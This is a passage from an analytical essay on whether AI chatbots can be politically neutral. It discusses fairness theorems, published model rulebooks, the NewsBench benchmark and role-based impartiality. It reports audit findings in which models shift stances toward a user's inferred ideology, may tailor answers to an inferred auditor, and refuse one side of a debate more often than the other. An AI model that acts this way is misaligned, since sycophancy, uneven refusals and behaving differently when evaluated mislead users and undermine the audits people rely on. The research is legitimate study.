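Training Qwen on only about 1,000 requests raised both scores, so the trade-off in Claude was not logically necessary. The researchers trained the model on measures closely related to their own test, so they could expect some improvement there. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test is stronger evidence, because its requests were quite different. But the helpfulness score averages single answers, so it doesn't show whether both sides got equal help.

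Refusing both sides equally often does not guarantee helping them equally either. In the 16-language study by Amayuelas and colleagues, four of the 11 models each refused at most one of 6,720 requests, yet these four were still less even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change than on other topics. Across all the models, refusals to argue against a position outnumbered refusals to argue for one by 2.86 to 1, mostly because of three models. Encouragingly, models whose neutral texts shifted less between languages also tended to treat opposing sides more evenly. The correlation was −0.65, with an uncertainty range of −0.90 to −0.08, so the link could be strong or very weak.

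The evidence that balance and diversity conflict is even weaker. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe a trade-off between covering many views and appearing neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a proposal for organizing model evaluations, treats their result as proof that covering many views differs from giving safe, centrist answers. Both claims rely on the correlation between coverage and perceived slant across seven models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the conflict could be severe or absent.

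A test's scoring instructions can also create a conflict. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reports that the original scoring of a 60-question test of how well answers cover different viewpoints often favoured answers that took one stance over answers that presented several. A company that relied on this scoring could conclude that viewpoint diversity requires one-sided answers. The researchers changed the instructions to reward an answer for including a person's view among others.

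The conflict between identical and fitted answers is easiest to see in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a study of 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, four systems behaved very differently:

- GPT-5.5 took a position with most users and moved it towards theirs.
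- Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with anyone.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else.
- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers.

Gemma came close to a rule of identical treatment, and GPT-5.5 came close to reflective neutrality. Claude and Grok met neither standard. Serving each user's wishes did not require their unequal treatment, and the developers could reduce it without giving up either aim. In the study, an answer that explains both sides without choosing counts as declining to take a position, so Gemma's users may still have got useful overviews. The researcher connected to Claude, GPT and Grok directly rather than through the companies' apps, so people who use the apps may see different behaviour.

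As with slant ratings, an average score would hide these differences. *Framing the Narrative* similarly found that ten models' stances changed with the user's ideology and wording. Leaving out information about the user may not solve the problem. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models may guess who is asking and adjust their answers to suit that person, even in a standard political questionnaire.

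### The comparison with algorithmic fairness

Critics of neutrality standards sometimes compare these conflicts with impossibility theorems about fairness. The theorems became well known through COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its makers replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that the same score indicated the same risk for both groups.

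Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that a program generally cannot have both calibrated scores and equal error rates. As *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains, the exceptions are groups with equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group reoffends, and perfect predictions. *Consider the Alternatives* (2021) cites a later result that calibration is hard to combine even with one equal error rate, such as equal false positives. Chouldechova's version, as Dai and Xiao give it, is:

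FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of people who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their FPRs must differ, unless the program flags only reoffenders or misses all of them.

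This result carries over to a chatbot that declines requests for false claims. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 8% of requests for a pro-ban essay and 2% of requests for a pro-legality essay ask for falsehoods. Suppose also that the model refuses 90% of these on each side, and that 80% of its refusals on each side are correct. The formula gives a false positive rate of about 2.0% for the ban and 0.5% for legality. The model therefore refuses honest requests for a pro-ban essay about four times as often as honest requests for a pro-legality essay, although it is equally reliable on both sides by the other two measures.

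A simpler limit applies to total refusals. Dai and Xiao cite a proof by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon that if a system makes a positive decision equally often for two groups, its error rates for those groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. If 8% of one group's requests and 2% of the other's are false, and the system refuses both groups equally often, its two error rates must add up to at least 6 percentage points, which matches the earlier example. Equal totals and accurate refusals therefore conflict logically whenever the shares of false requests differ, even if the system detects falsehoods perfectly.

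But the theorems apply only when each case has a correct answer, such as whether a defendant reoffended or whether a medical claim is false. "Should abortion be legal?" has no agreed correct answer, so there is no base rate to put into the formula. The fairness measures also describe the same yes-or-no decisions, so fixing some of them determines another. The four neutrality criteria concern different things, including the content of one answer, the treatment of a pair and a person's influence over their own choice, and no equation like Chouldechova's connects them. Their logical conflicts come from rules that require contradictory answers to the same request.

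The fairness literature also offers several ways to respond to a conflict, including accepting small differences. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that many models meet seemingly incompatible measures if developers allow a small margin of error. A company could likewise permit a difference of one or two percentage points in refusal rates. But a margin doesn't help when a user wants an essay without counterarguments and the rule requires them, because the essay must either include them or leave them out.

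A developer can also apply the two requirements to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires that a program's risk scores be calibrated and that the decisions based on them have equal error rates. A chatbot could similarly write the abortion essay as requested, then offer the other side's case in a separate message. This satisfies a user who wants a clean essay to hand in, but not one who wants to avoid any reminder of the other side.

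Someone may also decide that one of the conflicting measures was mistaken. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. By the same reasoning, a company might conclude that neutrality does not require identical answers for all users. It would then have to explain why answers may vary with a voter's stated priorities but not with her inferred religion.

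*Maximal Fairness* (2023) looks for sets of fairness measures that developers can satisfy together but can't add to without creating a conflict. Among seven common measures, it finds 12 such sets, none with more than three members. The same approach works for neutrality if the criteria are strict: every answer must be balanced and cover the main positions (diversity), mirrored requests must get equal treatment (symmetry), and users must get what they ask for (compliance). There are then two such sets. The first is balance, diversity and symmetry, which a model can meet by answering every request about abortion with the same full overview. The second is symmetry and compliance, which a model can meet by writing each essay exactly as requested. If balance and diversity apply only when the user hasn't asked for one side, a single model can meet all four criteria by giving an overview to someone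 who asks a general question and a one-sided essay to someone who requests one.

### Whether to keep measures that conflict

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep inconsistent measures instead of reducing them to a consistent set. They give three reasons:

- Different groups understand a value differently, so dropping a measure removes some people's view of it.
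- Words such as "fair" and "neutral" resemble Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of "game". Games share overlapping features without any one feature common to all, and a single measure captures only part of such a concept.
- A model trained on one measure may find a shortcut that raises its score without real improvement, and a second measure can block that shortcut.

The consistency-training study gives some support to the last reason. It reports that rewarding rhetorical symmetry alone pushes a model towards hedging everything, while rewarding helpfulness alone pushes it towards agreeing with whatever the user says. Using both rewards avoided these shortcuts. But both scores rose together, so the measures were compatible. The experiment therefore supports using several measures, but provides little evidence that contradictory ones are useful.

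Dai and Xiao consider this objection. They accept that measures can be diverse without being inconsistent, but reply that people's values conflict so often that any diverse set of measures will almost inevitably be inconsistent. That is a good reason to report several scores but a weaker reason to demand that a model meet all of them, since developers cannot train a model to both include and omit the same paragraph.

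They also describe the trade-offs in Fisher and colleagues' techniques as measurable and say that refusal achieved a safety score of 100%. The published test did not score safety. It counted how often models used each technique, and GPT-4o refused 100% of the harmful questions. The researchers rated safety and agency using their own judgment, so the ratings do not show how much agency a company would lose by choosing a safer technique.

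Dai and Xiao recommend that developers make inconsistent measures usable by setting an acceptable range for each one and documenting whose values it reflects. For abortion, a company might allow a refusal gap of up to two points and require an overview to cover at least four of the five main positions. It would also have to specify which rule to set aside when a user asks for only one side. Without such limits, the company could answer any complaint by citing whichever measure its model passed.

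## Weaker standards that may survive the objections

A company can accept that full neutrality is out of reach and still hold its model to a weaker standard. It could aim to make the model more neutral rather than perfectly neutral, or promise only to follow rules it has published. It could write separate rules for different kinds of request, or treat impartiality as a duty that comes with a particular job. Each proposal answers at least one of the earlier objections but still requires a choice that people with different politics would make differently.

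### More neutral and less neutral

Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality comes in degrees suggests a modest standard. Suppose a measure m gives every policy a number. Policy π is then more neutral than policy ρ if m(π) > m(ρ), and a developer should raise m as far as its other aims allow. This standard answers the objection that perfect neutrality is impossible.

The difficulty is in choosing m. Here are invented scores out of 100 for two chatbots:

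| Chatbot | Balance | Refusal symmetry | Exposure diversity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 95 | 40 | 70 |
| Q | 75 | 90 | 80 | 65 |

If all four criteria count equally, P averages 73.75 and Q 77.5, so Q is more neutral. If balance and refusal symmetry count for 40% each and the other two for 10% each, P scores 85 and Q 80.5. The choice between these weights is partly political. An opponent of abortion who thinks models refuse her side too often will care most about refusal symmetry, where P is ahead. Someone who wants each state to decide, a position two-sided answers leave out, will care more about diversity and prefer Q.

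Weights don't matter when one model beats another on every criterion, but neither P nor Q does. Such clear cases become rarer as the company adds criteria. If the scores were unrelated and each model were equally likely to lead on each of k criteria, the chance that one model led on all of them would be:

2 × (1/2)ᵏ

That is 1/2 for two criteria but only 1/8 for four. Real scores may rise and fall together, which would make more pairs comparable.

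Minimum scores don't remove the problem either. With a minimum of 60 on every criterion, Q passes and P fails, but the results reverse with a minimum of 80 on balance and symmetry alone. A company could instead choose a single measure, such as Stray's maximum equal approval, but it would have to persuade people that approval is the right thing to measure.

Degrees of neutrality are most useful when a company compares versions of its own model. It can require that no update lower any score, which avoids having to decide how much each score matters. But this rule favours whatever the company released first. If versions P and Q each score higher than the other on some measure, the rule blocks a change in either direction.

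### Neutral by published rules

A company can also publish a frame, meaning the rules and assumptions it has chosen for its model, and count an answer as neutral relative to that frame if the answer follows it. This meets the objection that every process contains substantive judgments, because the company discloses the ones it makes.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a frame of this kind, kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults when the company reorganized it in October 2026. Newsroom America reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer that preference from what they seem to want to hear.

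An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), explains how such defaults work. Every instruction has a level of authority, and only OpenAI can change instructions at the top two levels. Users must explicitly override a user-level default, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

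The objectivity default is fairly clear about Ana, the voter whose chatbot knows that she goes to Mass every week. The chatbot may use her history to understand what she means, but it shouldn't tilt an answer about abortion towards a ban because she is religious. If she asks for the case for a ban, the chatbot should give it. In principle, this settles much of the conflict between giving everyone the same answer and fitting answers to the user, but OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT, which began two days after the new version came out, found a slight drift towards users' own parties.

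Anthropic relies more on general principles. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic reasons that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its views could have an outsized effect on society. Claude may keep an opinion on abortion to itself, but it may not mislead people through selective emphasis or give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy. Writing a persuasive essay on request does not count as lying, because the user knows it doesn't express Claude's own view.

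Publishing a frame doesn't make it fair. Suppose a company announces that its model will give the case for legal abortion twice as much space as the case for a ban, and it always does. Every answer is neutral relative to the frame, but opponents of abortion still get a third of the space. Publishing the rule makes the unfairness easier for them to see, and they can switch if a model with a different slant is available.

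Publicity does rule out some frames. Immanuel Kant proposed that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it would fail once made public. A plan to argue covertly against users' views fails this test because it would no longer be covert once the company announced it. The two-to-one rule passes because it works just as well when public. Disclosure therefore protects better against deceit than against favouritism.

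Even that protection depends on how much a company discloses and how precise its rules are. Anthropic says it may use some narrower guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely, although it requires that all of them be explainable by the constitution's principles. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in products such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover unintended bias from the training data.

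Precision matters because hard political cases are where people need to know the rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes the company's aim on politically divisive topics as helping users explore multiple perspectives. A supporter and an opponent of legal abortion could both endorse that aim and still disagree about whether an answer must mention a twelve-week limit.

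Whoever writes the frame can also rewrite it. OpenAI published the October revision five days before the midterms. The revision kept the objectivity default, but no outside body had to approve it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. OpenAI will decide what to do with the replies.

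Anthropic faces similar criticism. An article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* says the constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency and accountability but could have gone further. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz would like the company to promise always to consult Amanda Askell, an Anthropic philosopher, and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the text, and to say publicly if it overrides them. This would make hasty changes harder but would do less about political slant, because an employee and a product of the company can't represent people on both sides of the abortion debate.

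### Different rules for different requests

A company can avoid most of the logical conflicts between the criteria by first sorting requests by type, as in the decision tree of Fisher and colleagues, and giving each type its own rule. An answer to a request is then neutral if it follows the rule for that type of request.

*NewsBench* is a developed version of this idea. One of its designers, Jillian Fisher, also led the paper that called political neutrality impossible, and the best verdict an answer can get is "approximate neutrality". The benchmark came about in these steps:

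1. Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders explained in interviews how they judge political information.
2. The designers turned their reasoning into a flowchart, which first classifies the request and then applies the standards for its type.
3. Specialists, such as an investigative journalist with decades on one beat, used the standards to label sample answers. Senior experts settled disagreements.
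4. The designers adjusted an AI grader until its verdicts matched the experts' labels well enough.

The rules for each type are fairly strict. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a companion paper, treats refusing to argue a requested position as a failure of neutrality, so a model can't score well by declining to answer. Each rule comes with examples of answers that pass and fail, and with tests in which graders replace or remove part of an answer to see whether the verdict should change.

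The experts applied these rules fairly consistently. On about 160 answers that the designers held back for testing, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The designers wanted at least 0.67. Agreement on which way a failed answer leaned was slightly below that, at 0.65. The AI grader, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same neutrality verdict as the experts on 86% of the test answers.

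The designers then put 3,135 requests to four models that were current in May 2026. Companies have since released newer ones.

| Model | Answers judged neutral | Direction of failures | Answers without a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 to 1 left | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 to 1 left | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 to 1 left | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 to 1 right | 57.1% |

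The ratios leave out failures with no clear direction. Gemini's lead over Claude on neutrality is too small to matter, since the grader's labels differ from the experts' about one time in seven. Claude failed less often than Grok, but its failures fell almost entirely on one side, while Grok's were less lopsided. Which of them is more neutral depends on how we weigh failure rate against lopsidedness, so the problem with degrees returns even within one benchmark.

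Sorting requests into categories can also be politically disputed in some cases. If "Explain why abortion is murder" is a request to argue a position, the model should make the argument, but if it is a question with a loaded premise, the model should correct the premise. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether "abortion is murder" is a false premise or a moral position. "Explain why abortion is just healthcare" creates the same difficulty for the other side. A consistent grader would at least put both requests in the same category, and mirrored requests could test whether it does.

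Factual claims can be hard to judge even when they are separated from values. Experts agreed much less on whether a claim was true (alpha 0.39) than on whether an answer was neutral. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. One disputed claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. This low agreement about truth complicates any standard that requires balance on values and plain answers on facts, including the one in the US federal rules.

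The flowchart also depends on whose judgment went into it. The designers recruited experts from different professions and political camps. When reasonable experts disagree deeply, a larger group considers the question. If that group can't agree, the majority decides, so the neutral answer is whatever most of the group thinks is neutral.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* leaves open whether another equally qualified panel would set different targets. One of its experiments suggests that who writes the rules can matter a great deal. A grader that followed the experts' rules agreed well with experts on which sources were bad (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79). Graders using rules that two AI coding agents wrote without expert guidance scored 0.03 and 0.30. The paper presents this as evidence for the value of expertise, but the result also shows that not everybody would arrive at the experts' standards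 independently. Rules for neutrality may vary even more, because the experiment concerned sources, where the markers of quality are relatively objective.

The designers do not claim to have found "the only or best definitions" of neutrality, and they accept that reasonable people can disagree about where the lines fall. A high score therefore means only that a company has satisfied one panel's view of neutrality. Critics can't fully examine that view, because the complete flowcharts are proprietary and the test questions are secret. Secrecy stops companies from training their models on the test, but it also prevents an opponent of abortion who disputes a verdict from tracing every step that led to it.

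### Impartiality as part of a job

Some occupations require people to be impartial at work, though nobody expects them to have no opinions. Someone in such a role must not favour one of the parties they serve while doing the role's task. This standard answers the objection that neutrality must rest on some value, because the role's purpose openly supplies one. It also narrows the baseline problem, since the role specifies who the parties are and what help they can expect. A court interpreter who faithfully translates a plea she disagrees with is a simple case, but other roles involve more judgment.

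The regulator Ofcom requires British broadcasters to present news with "due impartiality". "Due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so a broadcaster need not give every view equal time. On major political controversies, it must include an appropriately wide range of significant views, either in one programme or in clearly linked ones. A chatbot could adopt the same rule for questions about abortion, but someone would still have to decide which views are significant. Spreading the views across several answers would also work badly, because many users ask only once.

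Britain's civil servants must serve governments of different parties equally well. An official who drafts a bill for one government to restrict abortion should draft a bill for the next to protect abortion access just as carefully. Mirrored requests test chatbots against a similar standard. But an official is loyal to whichever government is in office, while a chatbot serves supporters of opposing parties on the same day.

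The Kalven Report, which a University of Chicago committee wrote in 1967, gives a different reason for restraint. It describes a university as "the home and sponsor of critics" and says the university should not itself be a critic. The university stays silent on political issues so that its professors and students can speak freely. It may still speak out when society threatens its mission of free inquiry, though people disagree about when that is. An AI company could use the same argument to explain why its model shouldn't volunteer a view on abortion. But a university can leave the arguments to its many scholars, who debate one another in public. The model may be the only voice in the conversation, so the company also needs a rule about how the model presents the arguments.

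Mediators help two parties reach an agreement without imposing one. American professional standards require them to withdraw if they can't remain impartial. Both parties know who the mediator is, usually agree to the choice, and can walk out. A chatbot that explains the abortion debate to Ana talks only to her. If it misrepresents opponents or supporters of legal abortion, they aren't there to object.

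None of these comparisons fits every request. When a model writes a speech for a campaign to ban abortion, it is more like a speechwriter, who would fail the client by giving the other side equal time. It is more like a broadcaster when it answers "Should abortion be legal?", and more like an adviser when it helps Ana with her ballot. A company that relies on roles must therefore decide which role each request calls for, which is the sorting problem again. It must also defend the purpose of each role. Paul thinks that nobody should explain the case for legal abortion, and telling him that a broadcaster's job includes explaining both sides will not change his mind.

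Role-based impartiality is easier to trust when someone else can enforce it. In 2019 Ofcom fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 for breaking impartiality rules in seven programmes, and RT failed to overturn the decision in court. British civil servants can report suspected breaches of their code to an independent commission, and those who break the code can lose their jobs. A mediator who takes sides can lose the parties' consent and future work. The Kalven Report has the weakest enforcement of the four, because it depends mainly on the university's own leaders and on professors willing to complain.

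AI companies face some of the same pressures. They publish their duties, outsiders can test their models with mirrored requests, and a US agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. Consumer law also forbids deceptive advertising, although a promise to be "objective" may be too vague for a court to find false. But an ordinary user has no independent body that can examine a complaint about a slanted abortion essay and require the company to act on it.

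*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, for the same reason that they can't audit their own financial statements. It adds that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the tests. Independent evaluators such as Forum AI can supply that expertise, but they can't order a company to change its model. A government regulator could, but in the United States it would face the free-speech limits and partisan distrust described earlier.

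A company could create a closer equivalent itself. Meta set up and funds the Oversight Board, which can overrule its decisions about individual posts. An AI company could let a similar board hear complaints about political answers, see its unpublished guidelines and publish rulings. The board would still have to judge which views on abortion are significant, but it would have to give reasons, and people on both sides could check whether it applied them consistently.
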